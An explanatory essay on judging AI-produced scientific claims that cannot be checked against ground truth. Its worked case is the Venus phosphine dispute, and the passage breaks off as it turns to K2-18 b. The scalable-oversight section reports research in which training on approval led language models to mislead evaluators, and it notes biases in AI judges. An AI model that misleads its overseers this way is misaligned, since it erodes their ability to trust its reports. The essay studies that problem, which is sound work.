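# Overseeing AI-generated scientific claims that cannot be checked against ground truth

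## What makes a claim uncheckable, and what overseeing AI involves

Ground truth is the actual state of affairs against which a claim can be checked. Scientists can eventually check most claims this way, but a few can't be checked with present means. Astronomers, for example, have argued for years over whether the clouds of Venus contain the gas phosphine and whether the planet K2-18 b, 124 light years away, has dimethyl sulfide in its atmosphere. Living things on Earth produce both gases.

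AI systems now also propose scientific results. The people who supervise these systems have to decide which results to accept and, during training, which to reward. When they cannot check a result against ground truth, they need another basis for those decisions.

### Degrees of checkability

Mathematical proofs are the easiest claims to check if they are written in a formal language such as Lean. Every step must follow from earlier steps by fixed rules, and a small program checks each one. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has released the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Claude wrote in Lean over 11 days, largely on its own. A person can accept the result by reading the statement of the theorem and having the program check the proof, without trusting Claude or understanding the argument.

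Other claims can be tested by experiment within days. If a model proposes that a compound stops a certain bacterium from growing, a laboratory can add the compound to one dish of the bacterium, leave it out of another, and compare the growth.

Sometimes the decisive experiment is known but years away. In July 2024 NASA's Perseverance rover took a core from a spotted Martian rock. The spots contain two iron minerals that microbes on Earth can help to form, but heat, acid or certain organic compounds can produce the same minerals without life. The surrounding rocks show no sign of heat or acid, and the mission's project scientist, in NASA JPL's *NASA Says Mars Rover Discovered Potential Biosignature Last Year* (2025), calls the non-biological explanations less likely but not ruled out. Laboratories on Earth could test these explanations properly, but the core is still on Mars. Phosphine on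 Venus is a similar case, since a future probe could test for it by sampling the clouds.

Astronomers can study the air of K2-18 b only through light, because no probe could reach the planet on any useful timescale. Indirect evidence like this can still be convincing when the signal is strong. The James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) found carbon dioxide on WASP-39 b, a hot giant planet that is also out of reach, and the gas's signal is easy to see in a plot of the data. Claims become doubtful when the evidence is both indirect and faint. Seager, Welbanks and colleagues (2025), in *Prospects for detecting signs of life on exoplanets in the JWST era*, conclude that JWST may never support a definitive claim of a biosignature gas, meaning a gas that life produces in amounts a telescope can detect. They expect weak signals from small planets, and they see no good way to rule out non-living sources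 on planets whose geology is unknown.

### How astronomers infer a gas from light

A spectrum records the brightness of light at each wavelength. Every gas absorbs its own set of wavelengths, so a gas between a light source and a telescope leaves dips in the spectrum. Narrow dips are called absorption lines, and broad ones are called bands.

Venus's warm cloud layers glow at millimetre wavelengths, and any phosphine in the colder air above absorbs a little of that glow at about 1.1 millimetres, the wavelength that makes the molecule spin one step faster. The resulting dip is a tiny fraction of the glow, and ripples from the instrument can hide it or be mistaken for it.

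This method fails for a temperate planet around another star, because the star's light drowns out the planet's faint glow. Astronomers instead wait for a transit, when the planet crosses in front of its star and some starlight passes through the ring of air around the planet's edge. At wavelengths that a gas in the ring absorbs, the ring blocks more light and the planet looks slightly bigger.

The size of the effect follows from simple geometry. Let $R_p$ be the planet's radius, $R_*$ the star's radius and $H$ the scale height of the air (the climb over which its pressure falls by a factor of about 2.7). Seager and colleagues take a ring three scale heights thick. Its area is $2\pi R_p \times 3H$, the star's disc has area $\pi R_*^2$, and the fraction of starlight at stake is therefore

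$$\frac{6HR_p}{R_*^2}.$$

For the Earth crossing the Sun, with $H$ = 8 km, that comes to less than one part in a million. Seager and colleagues assume that JWST cannot detect signals below about 30 parts in a million. So astronomers look at planets of small red stars, where the signal is 4 to 100 times larger, and preferably at planets with hydrogen-rich air, which has a scale height 14 times that of nitrogen. But small red stars tend to have spots, and a spotted star can produce wavelength-dependent dips even if the planet has no air.

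Four steps lead from the telescope to a statement about the planet:

1. The telescope records raw pixels.
2. Data reduction turns the pixels into a spectrum, and the analysts make assumptions along the way.
3. In a retrieval, a program fits many model atmospheres to the spectrum to find which gases, in what amounts, would reproduce it.
4. People decide what kind of planet would have such air.

Small differences early in an analysis can lead to very different conclusions. Two teams worked from the same JWST pixels of the planet TOI-270 d. Both found methane and water and inferred only slightly different amounts, but one team concluded that the planet has a hot ocean and the other that it has a massive mixed atmosphere over a rocky interior.

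A faint gas may leave no visible dip in the spectrum. Analysts then base a "detection" on whether the retrieval predicts the data better with the gas or without it. Both versions can be wrong, because the comparison can only select from the explanations it includes, called the model space, and the true explanation may not be among them.

### Sigma, Bayes factors and prior odds

One measure of a signal's strength is the p-value, the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there is no gas and the noise behaves as assumed. Sigma expresses the p-value on another scale, where 3 sigma corresponds to a p-value of about 0.003 and 5 sigma to about 6 in 10 million.

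The other common measure, the Bayes factor $B$, is the probability of the data under the model with the gas divided by their probability under the model without it. It says how far the data should shift someone's odds:

$$\text{odds after the data} = B \times \text{odds before the data}.$$

Astronomers often quote the natural logarithm of the Bayes factor, $B$. If $\ln B = 3$, then $B$ is about 20. If the odds that the gas was present were 1 to 1,000 before the observation, they are 20 to 1,000 afterwards, or 1 to 50, which is a probability of about 2%. Someone who started at even odds would end at 20 to 1 with the same data, a probability of about 95%.

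This is why "3 sigma" does not mean a 99.7% chance that the gas is there. The 0.3% is the probability of getting such data if there is no gas. Calculating the probability that there is no gas, given such data, also requires the prior odds. The two probabilities are easy to confuse. *Exoplaneteers Keep Overestimating Sigma Significances* (Kipping and Benneke, 2025) quotes a Cambridge University press release on K2-18 b that described three sigma as a 0.3% probability that the observations "occurred by chance".

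In work on exoplanets (planets of other stars), a further complication is that the sigma in a paper is often converted from a Bayes factor. A conversion table in Benneke and Seager's *How to Distinguish between Cloudy Mini-Neptunes and Water/Volatile-Dominated Super-Earths* (2013) pairs a Bayes factor of 21 with a p-value of 0.003 and with 3.0 sigma. But at even prior odds, a Bayes factor of 21 leaves nearly a 5% chance that there is no gas, about fifteen times the 0.3% that readers associate with three sigma. Thorngren, Sing and Mukherjee (2025) calculate in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Significance* that "2 sigma" by the same conversion amounts to odds of 2.6 to 1, which leaves a 28% chance of no gas.

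The conversion from a Bayes factor to sigma uses a formula in reverse. Statisticians had derived a ceiling on the Bayes factor that a given p-value can represent, $B \le -1/(e\,p \ln p)$, to warn that p-values overstate evidence. Kipping and Benneke argue that reversing the formula gives the highest sigma compatible with a Bayes factor, so the true value is generally lower. Thorngren and colleagues reply that it gives the lowest. The algebra supports them, because the ceiling falls as $p$ rises, so a Bayes factor of 21 would need a p-value of 0.003 or less. Their more basic objection is that the formula's assumptions don't hold for model atmospheres, which in their view makes the resulting sigma meaningless. Both papers recommend stating the odds.

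Odds have a weakness too, because they depend on the parameter ranges the analyst chooses. A Bayes factor averages a model's fit over every value in those ranges, so wider ranges lower the average. When Thorngren and colleagues widened the ranges in a toy problem, the Bayes factor dropped from 2,465 to about 10, although the fitted values hardly changed. They add that exoplanet researchers generally lack good grounds for choosing the ranges.

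The prior odds are even harder to estimate, and assuming ignorance about them doesn't help. A positive result can come from life or from a confounder, something lifeless that produces the same signal. According to *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround* (2026), staying open-minded about both how common life is and how often confounders occur can ruin the chances of detecting life, even with a survey on the scale planned for NASA's Habitable Worlds Observatory, because frequent confounders could explain a run of positives too well.

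### From a signal to a claim of life

In July 2021 a workshop of 125 astrobiologists and other specialists worked out a common way to assess reports of life beyond Earth. Meadows, Graham and colleagues (2022), in *Community Report From the Biosignatures Standards of Evidence Workshop*, set out the result as five questions, which astronomers now call the standards of evidence:

1. Is the signal authentic, or could chance, the instrument or the data processing have produced it?
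2. Is the identification right, or could contamination or some other real phenomenon give the same signal?
3. Could a process without life produce what the investigators found?
4. Would life plausibly produce it in that environment?
5. Do independent lines of evidence favour life, or count against it?

Questions 1 and 2 concern detection, and the others concern interpretation. For K2-18 b, the first two are about whether the dimethyl sulfide is there at all. Investigators may take the questions in any order, but the workshop wanted high certainty on detection before anyone put much effort into interpretation, which can require several disciplines or even new space missions. Under Question 4, life has to be a good explanation in its own right, even if the other explanations have been ruled out.

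The five questions have no set pass marks, so each field has to decide what counts as a significant signal or an adequate search for alternatives. In a review, the US National Academies found the questions clear and valuable but thought that universal adoption of any one framework would be difficult. In *K2-18b Does Not Meet The Standards of Evidence For Life*, Stevenson, Lustig-Yaeger and colleagues (2025) apply the questions to a live dispute and treat them as guidance rather than inviolable rules.

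NASA scientists had meanwhile proposed a ladder. Green, Hoehler and colleagues (2021), in *Call for a Framework for Reporting Evidence for Life Beyond Earth*, offered the Confidence of Life Detection (CoLD) scale as a draft, mainly to stop scientists and journalists from reporting every result as either "life" or "not life". Scientific American's *How Scientists Could Tell the World if They Find Alien Life* and NASA's *Are We Alone in the Universe?* describe its seven levels in plain terms. Here they are with oxygen on an Earth-like exoplanet as the example:

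| Level | What investigators must do | Oxygen on an exoplanet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect a possible sign of life | Find oxygen in the spectrum |
| 2 | Rule out contamination | Exclude light reflected from Earth |
| 3 | Show that life could produce the signal there | Find signs of an ocean |
| 4 | Rule out non-biological sources | Find methane too, which oxygen would destroy unless something replenished both |
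| 5 | Find a second, independent sign | See surface colours that suggest forests or algae |
| 6 | Rule out alternatives that others raise in response | Test each new lifeless explanation |
| 7 | Confirm with follow-up observations | Observe for longer, or with new telescopes |

A claim's level can fall as well as rise. In 1996 a team reported traces of ancient life in a Martian meteorite, ALH84001, but later work persuaded most of the field that the traces were probably not biological. Green and colleagues would place the original report at level 3, because the team had found features that life can produce, excluded contamination and shown that a biological origin was plausible, but had not met the criteria for a higher level.

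Level 4 and question 3 share a difficulty that care cannot remove, because investigators can rule out only the non-biological causes they have thought of. Philosophers of science call this the problem of unconceived alternatives. Gillen, Jeancolas and colleagues, in *The Call for a New Definition of Biosignature*, consider it especially serious in astrobiology, a young field in which many non-biological imitations of life probably remain undiscovered. They would reserve the word "biosignature" for a phenomenon that life could explain and whose potential non-biological causes investigators have "reasonably explored and ruled out". That standard seems sensible, but somebody still has to judge when the search has been reasonable.

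### Scalable oversight

Supervisors of AI systems must make that kind of judgement about work they may not be able to follow, a problem the field calls scalable oversight. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. A more modest definition, from 2016, is making effective use of limited human oversight when training a model. In current work the overseer need not be human. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes techniques by which less capable systems might oversee more capable ones, including debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. It also warns that these techniques could add to the danger if developers use them to build abilities that people cannot reliably monitor. *Comprehension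 Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using these techniques in production.

Companies train models on approval. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) outlines the usual procedure. A model produces two responses to the same prompt, and a judge, either a person or another model, marks the better one. Developers collect many such comparisons and either train the model on them directly or first train a reward model, which predicts which response a judge would prefer. In the second case, they then adjust the original model until its responses score well.

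If the judge can tell right from wrong, training a model on the judge's approval teaches it to be correct. Suppose a model analyses a faint spectrum of a planet's atmosphere and produces two write-ups. In one, it reports a gas at three sigma, with a clean plot and a confident discussion. In the other, it concludes that the data cannot settle whether the gas is present. A judge who cannot find out what the atmosphere contains will choose by what is visible, such as fluency, thoroughness or agreement with the judge's own expectations. Training then leads the model to produce more of whatever the judge chose. Because the atmosphere's actual composition plays no part in this process, the model's reports can grow more convincing without growing more accurate, even if the model has no intention to deceive.

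In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues measured this effect on questions and programming tasks with known answers. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the technical name for training on human approval. After this training, human approval rose by 14.3 percentage points on programming and by 6.0 or 9.4 on question answering, depending on the reward, but correctness barely improved. The evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming, and from 42.9% to 58.5% in one of the question-answering set-ups. Models trained on a better reward misled people far less often, so the problem was largely what the training rewarded.

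Models used as judges have biases of their own. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) varied features of responses such as length, structure, jargon and vagueness, and found that automated judges disagreed with the majority of human raters 39.4% of the time. The judges preferred the more structured response in 89.5% of cases.

Both results depended on having something to check the judges' answers against. Wen and colleagues had an answer key, and without it they would have seen only the rise in approval. Anthropic's 2022 proposal for studying oversight also needs an answer key, which it gets from specialists by using tasks that they can do but that neither ordinary people nor the model can do unaided. Specialists disagree about K2-18 b, so they can't provide an answer key there.

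Scientists can vet claims without ground truth. Other teams reanalyze the same data or collect more. They test a method on cases where they already know the answer, ask what other experts believe, and look for explanations that the original team left out. These practices developed among human researchers, who publish slowly and have reputations to lose. An AI system can produce analyses faster than anyone can repeat them, and *Comprehension Audits* found no literature on scaling human oversight to that volume of output. Copies of one model may also agree simply because they make the same mistake. So which of these methods would work on claims made by AI?

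## Phosphine on Venus, 2020 to 2026

In September 2020 a team led by Jane Greaves of Cardiff University reported a dip in the spectrum of Venus near 267 GHz, where phosphine absorbs. The James Clerk Maxwell Telescope (JCMT), a 15-metre dish in Hawaii, had recorded it in June 2017, and ALMA, an array of dishes in Chile, had recorded it in March 2019. The team calculated the signal's significance at up to about 15 sigma and inferred that Venus's atmosphere contains about 20 parts per billion (ppb) of phosphine.

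The team also released its data and processing scripts, so outsiders could repeat the whole analysis and change one step at a time. By the end of October three groups had done so, and none found convincing evidence of phosphine. The argument has now lasted six years, and it shows in detail what reanalysis can do when there is no known answer to check against.

### Why phosphine raised the question of life

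Phosphine is a molecule of one phosphorus atom and three hydrogen atoms. It would be unexpected on Venus because the atmosphere there is oxidised, so phosphorus should be bonded to oxygen. Jupiter has phosphine, but it forms in hot, dense hydrogen deep inside the planet. Clements (2023) explains in *Venus, Phosphine and the Possibility of Life* that on Earth the gas comes only from human industry and from oxygen-free places where microbes live, such as marshes, sludge and penguin droppings.

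The surface of Venus, at about 460°C, is far too hot for life. But about 55 km up, the temperature and pressure are close to those at the Earth's surface. Scientists have speculated since the 1960s about microbes in the clouds there, even though the droplets are largely sulfuric acid. In *Phosphine in Venus’ Clouds*, slides from a later talk, Clements, Greaves and Tang say the Greaves team wanted to set an upper limit on any such life and did not expect to find phosphine.

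Once they had a signal, the researchers considered possible lifeless sources, including lightning, meteorites and volcanoes. They calculated that the known ones fell short by several orders of magnitude, which left unknown chemistry or life. By a later estimate in the slides, volcanoes would need to produce the equivalent of Olympus Mons, the giant volcano on Mars, every 138 years to explain the signal. Chemists have since proposed light-driven reactions on acidic mineral surfaces, but according to *Prediction of sulphate hazes in the lower Venus atmosphere* (2025), no known lifeless source is sufficient.

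None of this matters if the gas isn't there, and most of the dispute has been about that.

### How fitting a curve can create a line

*JCMT-Venus* (Tang, Clements and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem caused by Venus's brightness at these wavelengths. Some of the radiation reflects inside the telescope and enters the receiver slightly late, and this delayed copy adds a ripple to the spectrum. A reflection across half a metre produces a ripple that repeats every 300 MHz. Longer paths produce finer ripples, some not much wider than the dip that phosphine would make. That dip removes only about 2 parts in 10,000 of Venus's glow.

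Astronomers usually deal with ripples by fitting a smooth curve, called a polynomial, and subtracting it. A 3rd-order polynomial can change direction at most twice, and a 12th-order one at most eleven times. For ALMA, the Greaves team fitted a 12th-order polynomial to the data within 40 km/s of phosphine's frequency on either side. (Astronomers give these frequency differences as speeds because motion shifts a line's frequency. Here 1 km/s corresponds to about 0.9 MHz.) They left the central 5 km/s on each side out of the fit because such a flexible curve would otherwise follow a real dip and erase it.

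Let $s(v)$ be the spectrum at distance $v$ from the expected frequency. The fit picks the polynomial $p(v)$ that minimises

$$\sum_{5<|v|<40} \left[s(v)-p(v)\right]^2 .$$

The strength of the line is then the depth of $s-p$ inside the gap divided by its scatter outside the gap. The fit minimises that scatter but does not use the data inside the gap, so nothing keeps the curve close to the data there.

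Suppose a spectrum contains no phosphine, only ripples that swing 10 units up and down. A flexible curve can follow the ripples on both sides of the gap, leaving 1 unit of scatter there. If a trough falls in the gap, the curve isn't fitted to it and may pass above it. Subtracting the curve then leaves a dip of about 10 units in a spectrum that varies by 1 unit everywhere else, which looks like a 10-sigma absorption line. A crest in the gap would produce false emission in the same way.

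### Running the recipe where there should be no line

Snellen, Guzman-Ramirez and colleagues (2020), in *Re-analysis of the 267-GHz ALMA observations of Venus*, checked whether this had happened. They repeated the published analysis and got the same dip, at about 18 sigma. Then they picked out other wiggles within 60 km/s of phosphine's frequency, centred the gap on each in turn, and produced five more "lines" above 10 sigma, three in absorption and two in emission. None matched a plausible molecule.

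With a 3rd-order curve, the phosphine dip fell to about 2 sigma. Even that is weak evidence, because the figure is calculated as if the noise were random, and the noise in these data was mostly ripple, which can reach 1.5 to 2 times its own standard deviation without any gas. The dip also depended on which pairs of antennas the analysts included. It reached 2 sigma only when they excluded pairs less than 33 m apart, as the Greaves team had done. It was at most 1 sigma when they included all pairs, and it disappeared when they excluded pairs less than 50 m apart.

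Greaves, Bains and colleagues replied in *On the Robustness of Phosphine Signatures in Venus' Clouds* (2020). They accepted that such fits can produce false lines but blamed misuse. They argued that the order should be one more than the number of peaks and troughs outside the gap. A lower order leaves ripples that hide a real line, while a higher order lets the curve create a false one. They counted only about three to five peaks and troughs in Snellen's test windows, so by their rule 12th order was far too high.

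That is a fair objection to the five extra lines, but it doesn't support the original line. In the same reply, the team conceded that the first ALMA analysis overstated the phosphine. The method works only if the ripples in the gap resemble those around it, and the team now inferred that the ripples in the ALMA data did not meet this condition.

Five hand-picked examples also can't show how often the recipe goes wrong. *The statistical reliability of 267 GHz JCMT observations of Venus* (Thompson 2020) measured how often it does for the other telescope, the JCMT. Thompson slid the fitting window along the JCMT spectrum one channel at a time, repeated the fit at about 4,500 positions, and recorded the deepest point in each gap. With a simple 4th-order curve, 65% of the positions gave a deeper dip than the phosphine candidate. With the Greaves team's procedure, which subtracts three polynomials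 in succession, 25% did. For a 3-sigma signal, the figure should be about 0.3%.

The two sides nearly agree on the arithmetic. Greaves and colleagues ran their procedure at 95 other frequencies, those of carbon compounds unlikely to exist in Venus's clouds, and 20% gave deeper dips than the phosphine candidate. But they had predicted the phosphine line's frequency before they looked, so they argued that a false line should count only if it also appears at its expected frequency. Only 2 of the 95 dips matched their expected frequencies as closely as the phosphine candidate did. The team judged that both were clearly caused by the instrument and put the chance of an unrecognised false line below about 1%.

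Position surely should count, since a dip at a frequency predicted in advance is stronger evidence than one found by searching. The 1% figure is less well supported, because the team reached it by discarding the two matches after seeing them, and by its own count the spectrum allows only about 70 fully separate tests. Even if none of those 70 had produced a match, the true rate could still be as high as about 4%.

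The team also made an argument that used no polynomials in the final step. They modeled the ripples in the JCMT data using the strongest regular waves they found there. Part of the disagreement was over what to count as noise. A 20 ppb phosphine line would stand 4.8 sigma above the uncertainty in the team's model, but only 3 sigma above the ripples themselves, which is how Snellen measured it.

These tests measure how often a method finds something where there should be nothing, so running them didn't require knowing what Venus's air contains. A supervisor could ask for the same test of an AI system's analysis.

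### A faulty calibration

Another reanalysis examined the calibration. ALMA responds unevenly across frequencies, and astronomers correct for this by observing a source whose spectrum they already know, here Jupiter's moon Callisto. Villanueva, Cordiner and colleagues (2020), in *No evidence of phosphine in the atmosphere of Venus by independent analyses*, noticed that the processing script lacked a setting needed to use the model of Callisto properly, which had put severe ripples into the spectrum. They told the observatory, whose staff found another flaw in an averaging step and reprocessed the data, along with other projects that had the same calibration problem. After the correction, the data no longer showed a 15-sigma line, and the Greaves team regards the analysis that had found it as superseded.

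Three groups within Villanueva's team then analyzed the corrected data with different methods. None found phosphine, and they set an upper limit of 1 ppb. In one analysis, they raised the polynomial order one step at a time. A 6th-order polynomial removed the ripples well, an 11th-order one gave much the same result, and a dip like the reported one appeared only at the 12th order.

The Greaves team still found the gas, but its estimate of the amount kept changing. *Re-analysis of Phosphine in Venus' Clouds* (Greaves, Richards and colleagues, 2020) reported a 4.8 sigma detection and a planet-wide average of 1 to 4 ppb, down from 7 ppb or more in the first ALMA analysis. *Recovery of Spectra of Phosphine in Venus' Clouds* (Greaves, Richards and colleagues, 2021) reported a 5.4 sigma detection and about 7 ppb from the same observations.

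They also said the criticism of 12th-order fits was out of date, because they no longer fitted such a curve to the finished spectrum. They used one at an earlier stage, while calibrating the instrument's response, on the advice of an ALMA specialist from outside the team. As a check, they used the same procedure to recover a spectral line of water containing deuterium, which both sides agree is real.

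According to the 2021 reply, Villanueva's team missed the phosphine because they included the parts of the planet with the strongest ripples in the data and kept the closely spaced antennas, which made the noise about 2.5 times higher. That can't be the whole explanation, because one of Villanueva's three analyses left out those antennas and still showed nothing. The reply also concedes that the planet-wide line is probably undetectable in the observatory's own reprocessed version, and that 1 ppb is a reasonable limit there. The line appears only with the special calibration or when part of the planet is discarded. Either choice may be correct, but the team that reported phosphine made both while looking for a particular line, so the resulting sigma is hard to take at face value.

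### Sulfur dioxide, and the problem of height

The calibration error affected only ALMA. Villanueva and colleagues proposed that the JCMT dip came from sulfur dioxide, a common gas on Venus. Its absorption line is just 1.3 km/s from phosphine's, which is less than the width of the dip. They modelled sulfur dioxide at levels similar to those spacecraft have measured, rising from about 30 ppb at 80 km to 300 ppb at 95 km, and it reproduced the whole dip.

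Greaves and colleagues replied that the dip is too wide for sulfur dioxide and lies at phosphine's frequency, though the second point rests on a discrepancy of only 1.8 sigma. They also calculated that sulfur dioxide would have had to stay at about 150 ppb for a week to explain the dip, while several years of monitoring at similar wavelengths had never shown more than 76 ppb. Villanueva's higher figures come largely from ultraviolet and infrared instruments, whose results scientists find hard to reconcile with the millimetre-wave ones.

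Later evidence favours Greaves on this point. The slides by Clements and colleagues cite a JCMT measurement of another sulfur dioxide line, taken at nearly the same time as the phosphine observations. That line was too weak to support Villanueva's explanation. Tang and colleagues monitored sulfur dioxide with JCMT in 2022 and 2023 and found amounts within the older range. But if Thompson is right that the dip is indistinguishable from leftover ripple, no gas, including phosphine, is needed to explain it.

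Villanueva's team also raised an objection that has held up better. Pressure broadens absorption lines, so phosphine's line is wider lower in the atmosphere. At an altitude of 70 km it would be 213 km/s wide, and a fit that flattens the spectrum outside a 10 km/s gap would remove it. By their calculation, a narrow dip can come only from phosphine above about 75 km. The main cloud deck lies below 70 km, and chemists expect phosphine to be short-lived above it.

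Greaves and colleagues agree that some of the gas must be that high, and that their original chemical model could not produce the line they observed. They suggested that air mixes upward faster than the few available measurements indicate, that something makes phosphine at that height, or that phosphine lasts longer than chemists expect. They still think phosphine in the clouds contributes to the line. But even a secure detection of this line would be only indirect evidence about the clouds, where the case for life is strongest.

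### Two readings of the SOFIA flights

Phosphine also absorbs at higher frequencies, which ground-based telescopes can hardly observe. SOFIA, an airborne telescope, looked for phosphine above Venus's clouds on three flights in November 2021, according to Science Focus' *Venus*. Martin Cordiner, one of Villanueva's co-authors, led the analysis. The team found no phosphine in the main set of absorption lines and set an upper limit of 0.8 ppb. A second set gave about 2.3 ppb, but at only 1.5 sigma.

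Greaves, Petkowski and colleagues (2022) used the same recordings in *Recovering Phosphine in Venus' Atmosphere from SOFIA Observations* and reported a 5.7-sigma candidate detection at about 3 ppb.

The main difference was the calibration. Astronomers normally convert the signal from Venus into a temperature by comparing it with signals from a hot and a cold reference source. But the ripples differ between the sky and the reference sources, so this step adds more ripples. The Greaves team skipped it, because the depth of a dip relative to Venus's glow can be calculated without the temperature. They then removed the strongest remaining waves and averaged 24 stretches of spectrum, covering four phosphine lines in each of six observations.

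Skipping an unnecessary step that adds noise is sensible but, as before, the method has to interpolate across the parts of the spectrum where phosphine lines should be. To check for false lines, the team repeated the analysis 50 times, interpolating across parts of the spectrum without phosphine lines, and found no comparable feature. This is useful evidence against a fitting error, but it can't rule out a false-line rate of about 6%, whereas 5.7 sigma would mean a rate of roughly one in a hundred million.

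The method also failed on SOFIA's second set of lines, where the ripples did not cancel, so those lines could not confirm the result. The team's own fit allows amounts as low as 0.8 ppb, at the edge of its 99% range. The two estimates therefore almost overlap, even though one team reported a candidate detection and the other an upper limit. Cordiner's team disputed the new interpretation in 2023 (Bains et al., 2024).

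### Does phosphine vary with the time of day?

If all the reported detections and limits are right, the amount of phosphine must vary a great deal. Greaves and colleagues proposed a reason in their paper on SOFIA. Sunlight destroys phosphine, and Venus's atmosphere circles the planet much faster than the ground turns. Air coming out of the night should therefore hold more phosphine than air that has just crossed the day side. They sorted six results accordingly:

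| Source of the data | Approximate height | Phosphine | Air observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| JCMT and ALMA, two results | 80 km or higher | 20 and 25 ppb | Moving into sunlight |
| SOFIA, as reanalysed by Greaves and colleagues | 80 km | 3 ppb | Has crossed the day side |
| Venus Express orbiter, infrared | 62 km | Under 7 ppb | Has crossed the day side |
| Ground-based infrared telescope | 60 km | Under 5 ppb | Has crossed the day side |
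| Pioneer Venus probe | 51 km | About 2,000 ppb | Moving into sunlight |

The time-of-day explanation helps the original claim because it turns failed searches into results that the theory allows. The team noticed the pattern after the results were in. If the time of day made no difference, three high and three low results would still line up this neatly one time in 20, and the team could also have tried sorting them by year, wavelength or latitude. Each result also comes from a different instrument, so nobody can separate the effect of the time of day from differences between instruments. The entries are not equally reliable either, because the table uses the team's own readings of the disputed JCMT, ALMA and SOFIA data. Its ALMA figure is far above the 7 ppb that the team gave in 2021.

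The proposal began as a way to reconcile conflicting results, but it can be tested, and the team was in a position to do so. On Earth, phosphine near the ground is about ten times more abundant at night than by day. If the same holds on Venus, one telescope using one procedure should find far more phosphine in air leaving the night side than in air that has crossed the day side. Roughly equal amounts would count heavily against the proposal.

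### The JCMT-Venus campaigns

Clements was already leading JCMT-Venus, a 200-hour programme with a new and more sensitive receiver. The team observed in February 2022, July 2023, August to September 2023 and April 2025, and had approval for a fifth campaign in July 2026. The campaigns cover different local times on Venus. A single run yields about 140 times as much information as earlier runs.

The team also changed how it removes ripples, and one of the new methods avoids curve fitting. Ripples come from the telescope and stay at nearly fixed frequencies, while Venus's own lines shift from day to day as its speed relative to the Earth changes. When the analysts subtract an early spectrum from a late one, steady ripples cancel, and a real line leaves a dip next to a bump. The slides by Clements and colleagues show the result for phosphine and water in the July 2023 data. However, the method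 depends on how steady the ripples are, and Tang and colleagues found that the finest ones vary enough from scan to scan to mimic or destroy an absorption line.

In the slides, the team concludes that phosphine is still there but may vary over time and across the planet. They present a preliminary day-night effect, and a phosphine line from a campaign in which sulfur dioxide was very weak, which would rule out Villanueva's explanation for that line. They also show a much broader phosphine line in the 2022 data. If real, this broader line comes from closer to the clouds, which would ease the problem of height.

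In a conference abstract also titled *JCMT-Venus*, Tang, Clements and colleagues (2026) promised to present a "re-detection" of phosphine and discuss its robustness in The Hague on 7 September 2026. The abstract gives no abundance, statistical significance or spectrum. The journal paper by Tang and colleagues, accepted on 12 November, is about water and sulfur dioxide, but it shows that the team now treats its errors carefully. They added artificial lines to the raw spectra to measure how accurately their method recovered them. A phosphine result tested in the same way would be much easier to assess than the 2020 one.

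The result would still come from largely the same people, using one of the original telescopes. The new receiver and methods would address many of the old objections, but not the worry that a team that has defended a spectral line for six years may make choices that favour it. Others still treat the question as open. *The science case for an in-situ measurement platform in the Venus clouds* (2026), from October, calls the 2020 detection "disputed", and in November Cowing (2026), in *Communicating The Uncertainty Of Extraterrestrial Life*, used the word "contested" to introduce a study of the detection's news coverage.

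### What shared data and scripts made possible

Because the Greaves team had published its scripts, Snellen and colleagues could run the exact procedure on other parts of the spectrum, Thompson could automate it, and Villanueva and colleagues could find a missing setting that the original team, the journal's referees and the observatory had all overlooked. Without the scripts, the critics could have said little more than that a 12th-order polynomial seemed high. All three groups thanked or commended the Greaves team for its openness.

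Villanueva's first critique did not include scripts, so Greaves and colleagues replied that they could not comment meaningfully on why the two ALMA analyses differed.

The exchange established that the original ALMA spectrum and the 15-sigma figure based on it were faulty. Both sides accept that a flexible fit across a gap can produce false lines if used badly, that the first chemical model does not explain the observed dip, and that the ALMA data show no detectable sulfur dioxide.

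Reanalysis did not settle whether Venus has phosphine. Greaves and colleagues write in their SOFIA paper that different authors count between zero and three detections of phosphine's spectral lines, depending on which methods they prefer. Reanalysis is good at exposing an error in a particular analysis but much worse at choosing between defensible analyses of the same weak data, because each team can point to the other's assumptions. Clements and colleagues similarly conclude in their slides that persuading people takes several methods and preferably independent data, which are hard to get if the signal changes over time.

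### What a probe in the clouds would add

A probe could sample the air directly at a known height, without the ripples that appear when a telescope views a very bright planet. Greaves and colleagues point out that DAVINCI, a planned NASA descent probe, could look for phosphine if engineers added one laser channel to one of its instruments. They and others have also proposed VERVE, a small probe that would travel with the European EnVision mission. It would cost 50 million euros, according to the Royal Astronomical Society's *Life on Venus?*. A private mission to Venus is waiting for its rocket, as David (2026) reported in *Rocket issues delay 1st-ever private mission to Venus*.

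Direct sampling can be ambiguous too. NASA's Pioneer Venus probe measured the masses of molecules as it fell through the clouds in 1978. Researchers who re-examined the records after 2020 found a signal at phosphine's mass, but hydrogen sulfide has nearly the same mass. *Venusian phosphine* (2021) treats a separate signal from phosphorus ions as the stronger evidence, because no other neutral gas expected on Venus yields a fragment of that mass. The amount remains very uncertain. The Greaves team has quoted both about 100 ppb and about 2,000 ppb from these data.

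A new probe would need an instrument that can distinguish phosphine from similar molecules, and its designers would have to consider when and where it enters the atmosphere. If it found no phosphine in air that had just crossed the day side, defenders of the claim could say that sunlight had destroyed the gas. The same result in air leaving the night side would be much stronger evidence against the claim. A clear detection would end the argument over the spectra and show how much phosphine there is at each height along the probe's path, but scientists would still have to find out what makes it.

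## Dimethyl sulfide on K2-18 b, 2023 to 2026

K2-18 b orbits a small red star every 33 days and receives about as much starlight as Earth does. It is 2.6 times as wide as Earth and 8.6 times as massive, which makes it a sub-Neptune, a common type of planet that the solar system lacks. Some astronomers think it may be "hycean", with a water ocean under a thin hydrogen atmosphere. Others think it has a deep atmosphere and no ocean.

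The dispute over phosphine on Venus is mainly about whether a dip in the spectrum is real. On K2-18 b, identifying which gas causes a feature has been at least as hard as determining whether the feature is real. Astronomers attributed a feature to the wrong gas once before anyone reported dimethyl sulfide (DMS) there, and better data have since revealed the mistake.

### A water signal that was really methane

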